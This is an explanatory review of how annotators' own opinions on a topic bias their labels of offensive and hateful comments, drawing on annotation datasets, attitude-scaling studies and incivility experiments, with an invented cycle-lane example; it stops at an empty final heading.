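# How annotators' own opinions affect their labelling of offensive and hateful comments

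## What does it mean to confuse one's own stance with a commenter's attitude?

To find offensive or hateful comments among millions, platforms and researchers usually use a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts from examples labelled by people called annotators. Annotators have to judge how the commenter treats a person or group, for example with respect, contempt or hatred. Many of them also have their own view on the comment's topic. If they base the label on that view, they may mark a polite comment as hostile because they disagree with it, or excuse an abusive one because they agree. Annotators show own-stance bias when their labels shift systematically according to whether they agree with the commenter.

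### How a comment gets its label

In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected labels for 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. They wrote guidelines with definitions, examples and decision rules, tested them on a preliminary batch and revised them. Nine annotators, three per country, then labelled the comments without seeing the video title or the surrounding discussion. Three annotators independently judged whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether it treated gender negatively, positively or neutrally. Koch and colleagues call the second judgement "evaluative stance", although it concerns how the comment treats people, not which side of an issue it takes.

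Koch and colleagues then combined the three annotators' labels by keeping any label that at least two of them had chosen. Of the 4,443 comments that a majority had judged to be about gender, 362 had no majority label for how they treated gender, because no two annotators gave the same answer. Koch and colleagues trained classifiers on the remaining majority labels and scored the classifiers by how well they reproduced such labels on comments held back from training. A classifier therefore gets a better score when it reproduces a mistaken majority label.

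Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive language and found that 48 resolved disagreements between annotators by simple majority, 27 brought in additional annotators and nine discarded the disputed comments. Only three of the 135 recorded the annotators' political leanings, so for nearly all of these datasets nobody can check whether annotators labelled their political opponents' comments differently from their allies'.

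Researchers routinely report inter-annotator agreement, most often as kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible value of that difference. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 German tweets into antagonising rhetoric, criticism or neither. They gave the same label to 74.6% of the tweets, but chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement, so kappa was (0.746 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or 0.57.

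A majority label hides any disagreement among the annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a dataset with separate labels for hateful and merely offensive posts.

### Stance, attitude and reaction

The commenter's stance is the position the comment takes for or against an issue. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) defines stance as being in favour of, against or neutral towards a target, which may be a person, a policy or a movement. The commenter's attitude is how the comment treats a person or group.

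Mohammad and his co-authors studied sentiment, meaning whether the language of a tweet is positive or negative, which is not quite the same as attitude in the sense used here. They had annotators label more than 4,000 tweets for stance and for sentiment in separate rounds. They then calculated how well someone could guess stance from perfect knowledge of sentiment, using the best rule for each of five targets. The average score was 53.1 out of 100, compared with 40.1 for always guessing the most common stance. The tone of a tweet therefore gives some information about the writer's stance but is often not enough to determine it. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a dataset of Arabic tweets, annotators also recorded sentiment regardless of the writer's stance.

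Grimminger and Klinger (2021), in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, come closer to the task at issue. They labelled 3,000 tweets from the 2020 US election campaign for stance towards each candidate and, separately, for hateful or offensive language. Of 842 tweets against Donald Trump, 18.5% were hateful or offensive, as were 26.7% of 404 tweets against Joe Biden. An annotator who treated opposition as hostility would therefore have mislabelled roughly three quarters or more of the opposing tweets. Some supportive tweets were also hateful or offensive: 12.9% of those favouring Trump and 11.4% of those favouring Biden. The exact shares deserve some caution, since one person did the final labelling and the search terms included mocking nicknames such as "Sleepy Joe", but only a very large error could hide a hateful or offensive majority among the opposing tweets.

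An annotator's own stance, which is their position on the issue, also differs from their emotional reaction, which is what the comment makes them feel. That reaction can have causes other than disagreement. Someone who wants more cycle lanes may be offended by a fellow supporter's abuse of drivers, and someone with no view on cycle lanes may find any joke about cyclists upsetting after a friend's accident. In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) draw a related distinction between hate, which they locate in the statement and the stereotypes it carries, and offence, which only the individual reader can report. They give the example of burning the US flag, which is more likely to offend an American than a European, though the act is the same.

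Stance and attitude are sometimes hard to separate, partly because of annotation guidelines. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, asked annotators to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy in German TikTok comments. The question about hostility lists "deportation rhetoric" as a sign of it. A commenter who calmly argues for more deportations is taking a position on policy, but an annotator who follows the question faithfully could mark the comment as hostile. That label would result from the definition. It would reflect own-stance bias only if annotators who favour deportations and those who oppose them labelled the comment differently because of their views.

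### An example: four comments on a cycle lane

Suppose a town has put a cycle lane on its main road, and the local newspaper's website receives these four (invented) comments:

- **A, for the lane, civil:** "Please keep it. My daughter can ride to school now, and the buses still run on time."
- **B, for the lane, contemptuous:** "Keep it. Drivers are lazy parasites who'd flatten a child to save a minute."
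- **C, against the lane, civil:** "Please take it out. Deliveries to my shop take twice as long and customers can't park."
- **D, against the lane, contemptuous:** "Rip it out. Cyclists are smug vermin and the town would be better off without them."

The newspaper asks two annotators to mark comments that show contempt for a group of people. One supports the lane and the other opposes it. If both judge the commenter's attitude, they give the same four labels. If each judges agreement instead, and marks as hostile whatever they disagree with, the labels come out like this:

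| Comment | Either annotator, judging attitude | Lane supporter, judging agreement | Lane opponent, judging agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: for, civil | Not hostile | Not hostile | **Hostile** (false alarm) |
| B: for, contemptuous | Hostile | **Not hostile** (missed abuse) | Hostile |
| C: against, civil | Not hostile | **Hostile** (false alarm) | Not hostile |
| D: against, contemptuous | Hostile | Hostile | **Not hostile** (missed abuse) |

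Each annotator wrongly marks one opponent's comment as hostile and misses one piece of abuse from an ally. Each also labels two comments correctly, but for the wrong reason. The lane supporter marks D as hostile because it attacks the lane, and would have done so even without the word "vermin". Real annotators are unlikely to be this consistent. More plausibly, an annotator judges the commenter's attitude most of the time, but when a comment is sharp or sarcastic, lets the label depend on whether they agree with it.

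This confusion doesn't always lower agreement scores. The supporter and the opponent disagree on all four comments, so their kappa is −1, and a researcher would probably notice a problem. But if the newspaper had hired two lane supporters who both labelled comments by whether they agreed with them, their labels would all match and their kappa would be 1, even though half the labels would be wrong.

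*A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* (Mohammad, 2016) proposes a questionnaire for labelling positive and negative language, with a note warning annotators that agreeing or disagreeing with the speaker "should not have a bearing" on the answer. The note's example is the tweet "Evolution makes no sense", which uses negative language whether or not the annotator believes in evolution. Mohammad also points to sentences such as "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1", where an annotator who supports Germany might be tempted to label the result instead of the words.

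Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that annotators may miss abuse because people do not want to call a statement racist or sexist if they agree with it, since the word would then apply to them too. Their position paper does not measure how often this happens.

### When the mistake counts as label noise

Whether any of this is an error depends on what the researchers asked annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a given definition and set their own beliefs aside. A social media company needs these labels if it wants a classifier to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own judgement, and researchers treat the differences between annotators as data, much like survey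 answers.

Label noise means differences, random or systematic, between the labels collected and those the task definition calls for. The newspaper's task was prescriptive, and its definition calls for "not hostile" on comment A, so the lane opponent's "hostile" is noise. If the newspaper had asked readers whether they personally found each comment hateful, a sincere yes from the lane opponent would have been correct, whatever the reason for it. Descriptive labels can still contain mistakes, but Röttger and colleagues note that without a specified right answer, mistakes are hard to tell from genuine differences in belief.

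Many datasets fall between the two. Wang and colleagues found that 23 of their 135 datasets reported no definition of what annotators were looking for, which leaves no standard for judging which labels are noise. Koch and colleagues call their procedure "primarily prescriptive" but kept every individual label, reasoning that annotators' beliefs can affect their judgements even under shared rules. An experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that detailed guidelines reduce disagreement between annotators, but researchers still dispute how much of the remaining disagreement is error.

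### Other reasons why annotators disagree

Annotators also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with their opinions. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, sort the causes into four groups:

- **Sloppy annotation** is carelessness. Someone clicks "hostile" on comment A while thinking about lunch.
- **Ambiguity** comes from sarcasm, metaphor, rhetorical questions, quoted speech and the like. "Wonderful, another cycle lane" could be praise or mockery.
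- **Missing information** arises when the text alone is not enough. "They should all be banned" might refer to cyclists or to potholes.
- **Subjectivity** comes from the annotators themselves. It includes how they take swearing, how they take threatening language, and what Sandri and colleagues call "personal bias", which is where own-stance bias belongs.

They applied this scheme to the dataset from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021), which contains 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five American crowd-workers, people paid per task through an online marketplace, had labelled each tweet as offensive or not. A linguist identified the main cause of disagreement for 2,574 tweets on which at least one worker had dissented. Subjectivity accounted for 1,699 of them (66%), ambiguity for 503, missing information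 for 360 and sloppy annotation for 12. Among the 1,756 tweets reserved for testing classifiers, personal bias alone was the main cause for 729.

These figures are weaker evidence that opinions drive disagreement than they seem. The linguist did not know what the workers believed. Sandri and colleagues inferred personal bias largely from the topic, reasoning that it was very likely whenever a tweet concerned something divisive. They also inferred that the workers who excused attacks on Trump were probably Biden supporters. Moreover, about 40% of the tweets fell into more than one category. The near absence of carelessness is probably due to Leonardelli and colleagues' quality control. They planted a tweet with a known answer in every batch of five and dropped workers who scored below 70% on these tweets. But three expert linguists had all agreed on the planted tweets, so a worker who went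 wrong only on debatable comments from the other side could easily have passed.

The linguist looked only at tweets with a dissenting vote, so if all five workers shared a stance and made the same mistake, the analysis excluded the tweet.

Annotators can also differ systematically without taking sides. In *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026), three experts labelled borderline posts from covert influence campaigns as either hateful or merely divisive. One labelled 30 of 102 posts as hateful, another 34 and the third 42. This difference may reflect only how strict each person is. A strict annotator would mark more comments on both sides of the cycle-lane dispute, whereas own-stance bias would lead an annotator to treat A and C differently.

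### Why more annotators may not help

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect more of them, which works well for random error. If each annotator independently has a 20% chance of mislabelling comment A through inattention, a majority vote of three annotators is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 1%.

Now suppose that the errors come from stance. Say that 70% of lane opponents would call comment A hostile and 5% of lane supporters would, and that four in five of the available annotators are opponents. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator calls it hostile is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57. Since this is above one half, each additional pair of annotators makes the wrong majority more likely:

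| Source of error (invented figures) | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Stance, four in five oppose the lane | 57% | 60% | 68% |
| Stance, half oppose the lane | 38% | 32% | 19% |

A balanced pool does better, as the last row indicates, but it improves slowly as the researchers ask more people. If they use the share of "hostile" votes instead of a majority label, asking more people doesn't help, because the share settles near 38% when it should be zero under the definition.

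Aggregation can still be useful. Hakimi and colleagues had an independent expert relabel 120 of their TikTok comments without seeing the crowd-workers' answers. The expert's kappa was 0.73 with the majority label and averaged 0.65 with individual workers, while the workers' average kappa with one another was only 0.47. Hakimi and colleagues take this as a justification for majority labels, and it is reasonable evidence that combining votes removed some individual error. It does not rule out a shared bias, because the expert and most of the workers would also agree if they leaned the same way on immigration.

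## Why can an opposing view read as hostile?

In comment C of the cycle-lane dispute, a shopkeeper politely asks the town to remove the lane because deliveries take twice as long. The comment shows no contempt for anyone, so a lane supporter who labels it hostile has made a mistake. Psychology offers at least three explanations: contrast, group loyalty and substitution. They predict different mistakes on different comments, so a remedy based on one explanation may not prevent the mistakes predicted by another.

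Contrast is the idea that people with a strong position judge other positions against it, so a moderate opposing statement seems more extreme than it is. The lane supporter, for example, reads "please take it out" and pictures a campaigner against all cycling. Contrast changes only how extreme the commenter's stance seems. To mislabel the comment, the annotator must also take an extreme stance as a sign of contempt.

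Group loyalty can make a comment seem hostile even without a disagreement about policy. People like to think well of the groups they belong to, so an attack on their own side looks worse to them than the same attack on the other side. A cyclist would be more shocked by comment D, which calls cyclists vermin, than by comment B, which calls drivers parasites, while a driver would be more shocked by comment B. Loyalty does less to explain why a lane supporter might find comment C hostile, since it attacks nobody, unless the supporter sees the shopkeeper as part of the other side.

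Attribute substitution, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, means answering an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. To judge whether a comment meets the definition, an annotator has to remember the definition, work out whom the comment is about and separate its tone from its position. Deciding whether they dislike the comment is much easier, so they may answer that question instead. If they do, their labels should reflect dislike from any cause, including a feeble joke or bad spelling.

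| Mechanism | What should shift the label | Where the shift should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Distance between the annotator's stance and the commenter's | Committed annotators reading moderate comments |
| Group loyalty | Which side attacks and which side it attacks | Attacks between groups, even with no issue at stake |
| Substitution | How much the annotator dislikes the comment, for any reason | Comments that are hard to judge by the definition |

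All three could happen at once. Contrast might make a comment seem extreme, which might make the annotator dislike it, and that dislike might then determine the label.

### Contrast and the people who built attitude scales

Psychologists worried about contrast long before anyone labelled comments for a classifier. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured*, Thurstone (1928) proposed a way to measure people's attitudes to issues such as pacifism or the prohibition of alcohol. A researcher collects about a hundred statements and asks two or three hundred people to sort them into eleven piles, from most strongly in favour to most strongly against. A statement's scale value is the median of its placements, the point with half of them below it and half above. Other people then say which statements they endorse, and the scale values of those statements are used to measure their attitude.

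Much like annotators under a prescriptive scheme, the sorters had to judge what a statement expressed and set aside what they thought of it. Thurstone realised that his method depended on their ability to do this. He wrote that if militarists and pacifists placed the same statement differently, the scale would only describe the people who built it. He assumed for the time being that they would place it alike, and suggested testing this by building the same scale twice, once with sorters from each side.

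For *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale*, Hinckley (1932) gathered opinions about the social position of Black people in the United States from published writings, students and professors, and narrowed them down to 114 statements. He recruited 850 students, 600 of them white and 250 Black, from nine schools and colleges. Each student first ticked the statements closest to their own view, then sorted cards bearing the 114 statements. Hinckley left out the neutral white students and calculated separate scale values for white students prejudiced against Black people, white students who favoured them, and Black students.

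The values from the two white groups correlated at .98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Those from the prejudiced white students and the Black students correlated at .935. The two white groups also put the 32 statements in Hinckley's final scale in the same order, with one exception. He concluded that the sorters' opinions do not affect a carefully constructed scale.

A high correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If one group had placed every statement two piles higher than the other, the correlation would still have been 1, because a uniform shift doesn't change a correlation. Hinckley calculated that the average shift between the two white groups was only 0.27 of a pile, with the prejudiced students judging statements to be slightly more favourable to Black people than the other white students did. Contrast would produce a shift in this direction, because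 a more favourable statement is further from a prejudiced student's own view, but Hinckley considered the difference too small to matter. He gave no such figure for the Black students.

### Did Hinckley discard the most committed judges?

A more serious problem with the sample was that Hinckley excluded every student who put 30 or more of the 114 statements in one pile. He reasoned that the statements were spread fairly evenly over the scale, so anyone who bunched them together must have been careless. He had noticed such bunching among some white students and especially among Black students.

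In 1952 Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif argued instead that strong feelings about an issue lead people to bunch statements together. If they were right, Hinckley had discarded the students most likely to contradict his conclusion.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose ten committed students sort a neutral statement. Four put it in pile 1, and the other six put it in piles 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7. The median is 4.5. If those four have also put 30 statements in pile 1, the rule excludes them, and the median of the remaining six is 6, the middle of the scale. The group now seems to have no bias because the rule has removed the students who saw the neutral statement as hostile.

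In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, Sherif later summarised the experiments he and Hovland ran to test their explanation. About 300 students, a third of them Black, sorted Hinckley's statements in two sessions about two weeks apart. They used eleven piles in one session and as many as they liked in the other. Students with strong views put a disproportionate number of statements at the end of the scale opposite their own position. The neutral statements moved most, mainly towards that end.

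Sherif thought carelessness was a very unlikely explanation, because the students who bunched statements when they had eleven piles were the same ones who used only three or four piles when they could choose the number. This isn't conclusive, since a student in a hurry would also prefer a few big piles in both sessions. Carelessness explains the direction of the bunching less well, because a careless sorter has no obvious reason to choose the pile furthest from their own opinion.

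Hinckley's own paper confirms part of Hovland and Sherif's account, namely that he used the rule and that Black students, who had the most at stake, were especially likely to bunch statements together. But Hinckley did not report how many students he discarded or what the scale values would have been with them included, so his paper can't show how much the rule changed the result.

Other committed students may have been missing too. At one college the exercise angered students, and about half the class refused to take part. Hinckley found that the other half sorted much like everyone else and took this as a sign that strong emotion makes no difference. But the students who minded most were presumably among those who refused.

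Hinckley's result is still useful. Among students who spread the statements over the scale, opposite opinions made very little difference to where they placed each one. Annotators who disagree about an issue can evidently agree about what a statement says. The doubt concerns people with the strongest views, and a researcher who drops annotators for using one label too often may be repeating Hinckley's mistake of excluding them.

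### What the later sorting studies add

Harry Upshaw suggested that Sherif and Hovland's committed students held views beyond the range of the statements, so that every statement lay on the same side of their own position. Critics also objected that the study had not recruited a group known in advance to be hostile to Black people, so something other than commitment, such as schooling, might have set the Black students apart.

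LaFave and Sherif (1968), in *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure*, tried to answer both objections. They had 317 students sort 25 short descriptions of people, ranging from a white person who would marry a Black person to someone who would stop Black people from voting. The group included 95 Black students at a segregated state university, 78 members of a fraternity known for its attachment to southern traditions, and 144 white students from ordinary classes. Each student could use any number of piles, then marked the piles as acceptable or objectionable, or left them unmarked.

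Among the ordinary white students, 36% used five or more piles, compared with 23% of the fraternity members and 7% of the Black students. 87% of the Black students and 59% of the fraternity members found more descriptions objectionable than acceptable. Strong views on either side therefore went with using fewer piles and rejecting more descriptions, which makes it harder to attribute the earlier results to schooling.

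This is not enough to show contrast, because the number of piles doesn't indicate which way a description moved. LaFave and Sherif also found that students differed more over moderate descriptions than over extreme ones, as contrast predicts. But we would expect some of this difference even without contrast, because a description near the end of the scale can move in only one direction.

It is also unclear who was right. One "moderate" description was of a man who doesn't mind eating in the same restaurant as Black people as long as they don't sit at his table. A Black student who put this man among the segregationists may have understood him correctly. LaFave and Sherif classed him as moderate because his median position in an earlier round of sorting was in the middle. If the people in that round were too lenient, the Black students' apparent displacement would partly be a correction.

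In *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, Sherif, Kelly and colleagues separated how much people cared from which position they held. Across five studies, people who were more involved made coarser distinctions when judging beliefs about their reference group, the group they identify with. Involvement also varied among people who took the same position. Asking annotators only whether they support or oppose something may therefore not be enough, because two supporters who care to different degrees could judge the same comment differently.

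The distance between a comment and an annotator's own opinion may also affect how hostile the comment seems. *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* reports experiments in which people judged lifted weights after being given a reference weight. The hypothesis was that a reference point at or just beyond the end of the series draws judgements towards itself (assimilation), while a remote one pushes them away (contrast). If opinions work the same way, a lane supporter might read "keep the lane, but let vans stop before nine" as full support, and overstate the opposition only in comments further from their own view. Own-stance bias would then be smallest for mild disagreement. The experiments did not test opinions, so the analogy needs its own evidence.

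### When both sides see the same text as hostile

The sorting studies concern how favourable a statement seems. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) is more relevant to perceived hostility. Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers the same American television news reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut, and each side thought the reports were biased against it. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect.

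Contrast would explain the result, since a report in the middle is far from the views of both sides. Loyalty would explain it too, because the reports discussed the conduct of groups the viewers cared about. Viewers may also have heard the same thing as everyone else but thought a fair report would have been kinder to their side. Similarly, an annotator could recognise the insult in a hostile comment but leave it unmarked because she thinks the target deserved it.

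Accusing a news article of bias is also different from accusing it of contempt. A supporter of cycle lanes can think a newspaper article is unfair to cyclists without thinking that its author despises them.

### Criticism of one's own camp

Liang and Zhang (2021), in *Partisan Bias of Perceived Incivility and its Political Consequences*, ran two survey experiments in Hong Kong to test how uncivil people perceive online comments to be. The first had 1,207 respondents, 587 of whom identified with the localist, pro-democracy or pro-establishment camp. Each respondent read one of three news stories about a controversial issue, such as the future of "one country, two systems", and then saw two comments supposedly picked at random from social media.

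Liang and Zhang inserted the name of a camp into ready-made comments. The civil comments disagreed without insults, for example by saying that the camp's claim was unconvincing because the camp had no evidence. Respondents in the uncivil condition saw one comment that accused the camp of lying and another that swore at it. They randomly assigned each partisan to civil or uncivil comments, and to comments aimed at their own camp or an opposing one. Because the wording didn't depend on the target, any difference between targets must come from the reader.

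Respondents rated each comment from 1 to 7 on four scales: civil or uncivil, polite or impolite, necessary or unnecessary, and respectful or disrespectful. Liang and Zhang averaged the four. The regression they report implies these mean ratings, where higher is more uncivil:

| Comments | Aimed at the opposing camp | Aimed at the respondent's own camp |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disagreement | 2.8 | 4.1 |
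| Accusation of lying and swearing | 3.9 | 5.3 |

Respondents rated comments about 1.3 points more uncivil on average when the target was their own camp rather than the opposing one. They rated uncivil comments 1.1 points higher than civil ones. They therefore found a calm remark that their own side lacked evidence about as uncivil as an accusation of lying and an obscenity aimed at the other side. The target had a similar effect on the ratings of civil and uncivil comments.

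The 620 respondents who belonged to neither camp gave ratings between those of the two partisan conditions. Liang and Zhang treat them as a reference group, which would mean partisans judged criticism of their own side too harshly and criticism of the other side too leniently. This is plausible, although people who avoid taking sides may also differ from partisans in how much political rudeness they notice.

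In the second experiment, which had 611 respondents, each partisan saw either only swearing or only accusations of lying. The target again made a large difference, of 1.7 points.

These effects are large, but they don't show which mechanism causes them. A comment that criticises a localist's camp also expresses an opposing view, and the localist probably dislikes it, so contrast, loyalty and substitution all predict a higher rating. Liang and Zhang favour an explanation based on group identity and motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. They acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the comments made respondents feel their identity was threatened or want to defend their camp.

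Respondents also reported how sad, angry or anxious the comments made them, and their answers did not differ significantly between the conditions. This counts somewhat against the idea that people label a comment by how upset it makes them. It is weaker evidence against substitution in general, because someone can dislike a comment without being upset by it.

The rating scales may have encouraged respondents to rate their disagreement instead of disrespect. A localist could sincerely call a polite criticism of localists "unnecessary" just because they think it is wrong. The four scales were so closely related (their internal consistency was 0.94 out of a possible 1) that respondents may have been giving a single overall verdict. Their average can't separate "this is disrespectful" from "I don't want to hear this". An annotator with a written definition of contempt has less room to label a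 comment by whether they agree with it.

Respondents who rated the comments as more uncivil were a little less willing to join a discussion of the issue and had a larger gap between their feelings toward the rival camps. Because respondents rated the incivility themselves, these links don't prove that perceived incivility caused either reaction.

### Does ambiguity cause the bias?

One might expect annotators to rely on their opinions when a comment is unclear. A sarcastic remark can be read in two ways, and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret information to fit one's existing beliefs) would favour the reading that suits the annotator's side. Substitution would have the same effect, because an unclear comment makes the question annotators are supposed to answer harder.

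Liang and Zhang found what looks like the opposite. They asked respondents how easy it had been to rate each comment and reversed the answers to get a score for perceived ambiguity from 1 to 7. The less ambiguity respondents reported, the more the target mattered. Their regression gives these predictions for civil comments in the first experiment:

| Perceived ambiguity | Aimed at the opposing camp | Aimed at own camp | Difference |
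|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | −0.1 |

At 5 and above, the difference was no longer significant, although only 52 respondents were that unsure. To explain this, Liang and Zhang propose that people defend their side when they sense a threat, and that only clearly uncivil comments are threatening.

As ambiguity rises, both columns approach 4, the middle of the scale. This may simply be because people who aren't sure how to rate something often choose the middle. If everyone does so, any difference between groups shrinks. The uncivil comments end up a little higher, at about 4.7, but their ratings also converge across the two targets. Most of the change also comes from comments aimed at the other side. The respondents who found the task easy differed mainly in being confident that criticism of their opponents was perfectly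 civil, which is hard to explain as a response to a threat.

Strong views could also both bias a rating and make it feel easy. Sherif mentions a 1955 study in which people with extreme positions on war gave negative judgements more often, and more confidently, than moderates did. Substitution might have the same effect, because someone who answers an easy question in place of a hard one will report that the question was easy. How easy a respondent found a comment to rate is therefore a poor measure of how ambiguous it was.

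A better test compares comments that differ in ambiguity. Liang and Zhang compared accusations of lying with swearing, which respondents found slightly easier to rate. In the first experiment, the target of the comment affected ratings by 0.33 points more for accusations of lying than for swearing. In the second, where they assigned the type of comment at random, this gap was 0.11 points and could easily have been due to chance. If anything, then, respondents were more biased when rating the more ambiguous comments.

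But the two types of comment hardly differed in ambiguity. Respondents in the first experiment gave accusations of lying an average of 3.07 and swearing 2.92. Neither experiment included comments made ambiguous by sarcasm, quotation or metaphor, which cause much of the difficulty in real labelling. Liang and Zhang's results show that own-side bias can be large on comments that people find easy to judge, but not whether making a comment more ambiguous would increase it.

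Researchers who look for bias only in the comments that annotators mark as difficult could miss cases in which an annotator is both confident and partisan.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

An annotator may also know, or guess, which side a commenter belongs to. *Personal and Public Levels of Political Incivility* (Muddiman, 2017) reports two experiments in which Americans rated 24 one-sentence descriptions of political behaviour from 1 (extremely civil) to 5 (extremely uncivil). Some described insults or shouting, others a refusal to compromise, and others respectful behaviour. For each participant, the politicians belonged to the participant's own party, the other party or no stated party. In one version, for instance, the Democrat Debbie Wasserman Schultz called Republicans delusional, and in another the Republican Nikki Haley said this of Democrats.

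Muddiman deliberately left policy issues out of the sentences, so participants were unlikely to be reacting to a politician's position on an issue such as taxes. This makes the experiments more useful than the Hong Kong ones for isolating the effect of loyalty.

The first experiment had 258 participants, and this comparison used the 207 who were partisans. Their average rating was 2.90 when the politicians came from their own party and 3.35 when the politicians came from the other party. The second experiment had 1,024 participants, including 698 partisans, and found an effect of the same size, with a Cohen's d of 0.83 in both. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

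The raw difference in the first experiment was less than half a point on a five-point scale. d is high partly because each person's score is an average over 24 sentences, which reduces the random variation between scores. An effect of this size on someone's average may not change many of their labels for individual comments.

Partisans in the first experiment rated the other party about the same as politicians with no stated party (3.31), so their bias was in excusing their own side. In the second, they were also significantly harsher on the other party than on politicians with no stated party. Party made no such difference when the behaviour was respectful, so Muddiman's participants didn't see a polite exchange as rude just because an opponent took part in it.

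This seems to conflict with the Hong Kong results, where the target affected even civil comments. But Liang and Zhang's civil comments still criticised someone, whereas the civil politicians in Muddiman's sentences had respectful discussions or worked on a compromise. Comment C is in between, because it opposes the lane supporter's view but doesn't criticise lane supporters. Neither team tested a comment like that.

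Muddiman's design also can't show whether people reacted to who was speaking or to who was being insulted. When Haley calls Democrats delusional, a Democrat reads both an opponent's words and an insult to their own party. Separating the two would require cases in which people attack their own side, such as a cyclist calling other cyclists smug.

A more recent experiment suggests that the speaker's party matters less when readers have other things to consider. In *Incivility Does Not Exist*, Vargiu, Nai and Garzia (2025) showed 1,884 Americans pairs of fictional candidates, each with four tweets. The last tweet always insulted or mocked the candidate's opponents, for example by calling them idiots and morons. The researchers randomly varied the candidate's gender, party and leadership style, whether the attack was retaliation, and several other details. This design, called a conjoint experiment,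 lets researchers estimate the separate effect of each detail.

On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated an attack 2.68 points less uncivil when it came from their own party than when they didn't know the candidate's party, and 3.93 points more uncivil when it came from the other party. The 6.6-point gap between own and other party is a little under 0.3 standard deviations. Vargiu and colleagues had not registered a hypothesis about party in advance, so the result deserves slightly less weight than one from a planned test. But the party difference held up in all their checks, while none of their predictions, including those about gender and retaliation, were confirmed.

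The study's title overstates its findings. Respondents rated the same kinds of attack differently depending on who made them, but every candidate in the experiment attacked somebody, so the results can't show that people fail to distinguish attacks from civil speech.

### What happens when people answer the easy question?

None of these researchers set out to test substitution, but a dataset of real comments gives an idea of what labels would look like if people answered "do I dislike this?". In *Incivility and Political Identity on the Internet*, Rains, Kenski and colleagues (2017) studied 2,428 comments on 32 political stories in an Arizona newspaper. Trained coders marked 21% of the comments as uncivil because they contained name-calling, vulgarity, accusations of lying or similar features. The newspaper's readers had also given the comments thumbs up or thumbs down.

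Uncivil comments received more of both. The commenter's political side, which the coders inferred from screen names and profile pictures, affected thumbs down more than civility did. A civil comment from a recognisable conservative got an estimated 7.5 thumbs down, while an uncivil comment from anyone else got an estimated 5.3. Measuring incivility by thumbs down would therefore rank those two kinds of comment in the wrong order.

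Rains and colleagues suggest that readers supported members of their own group, but they could not check this because they didn't know the politics of the people who clicked. Those readers weren't mistaken, since the newspaper had asked only whether they approved. The comparison shows that approval and civility can differ sharply in ordinary political discussion. It doesn't show whether annotators who are asked about civility inadvertently answer about approval instead. Testing that requires experiments that make the civility question harder or easier and compare the resulting labels.

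### How much do people on opposite sides still agree?

Much of the same evidence suggests that perceived hostility depends more on behaviour than on party. In Muddiman's first experiment, the average rating was 1.68 for respectful behaviour and 3.88 for insults and similar acts, a difference of 2.2 points, compared with 0.45 for party. Participants considered insults worse than a refusal to compromise, and both worse than respectful behaviour, whichever party they were rating. Partisans seem to rank behaviour in roughly the same order but judge their own side less harshly.

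The Hong Kong respondents also recognised uncivil wording when it was aimed at their opponents, rating it about a point higher than civil criticism of the same people. But they had no common threshold for incivility, so a cut-off at 4 on the seven-point scale would have classed much of the polite criticism of a respondent's own camp as uncivil.

Solomon and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory Interparty Disagreement*, found that Democrats and Republicans largely agree about what hate speech social media companies should remove, although they don't realise it. This is important counter-evidence, because decisions about removal are closer than politeness ratings to what platforms want from annotators. The agreement may also reflect the subject matter. Party loyalty obviously bears on how people judge an insult to a political party, but much less on how they judge an ethnic slur, which supporters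 of both parties may condemn.

This broad agreement can exist alongside own-stance bias. Two groups can agree that slurs are worse than sarcasm, and approve of removing about the same share of posts overall, while each is slightly more forgiving of its own side. To detect the bias, researchers have to compare how both groups judge the same comment, or how one group judges matching comments from both sides. The bias would not show up in averages over a mixed collection of posts, because each group's leniency towards its own side would offset its severity towards the other.

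These incivility experiments used survey respondents, not trained annotators. Liang and Zhang, Muddiman, and Vargiu and colleagues asked them how civil or acceptable something seemed. This is a descriptive task, so a localist who found criticism of localists rude was answering truthfully. Respondents had no definition to apply, no training on practice comments and no instruction to set their politics aside. Their first impressions are therefore probably more biased than a careful annotator's labels. How much more depends on how well annotators can follow a definition that conflicts with their impression.

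## Do annotators label views they oppose more harshly?

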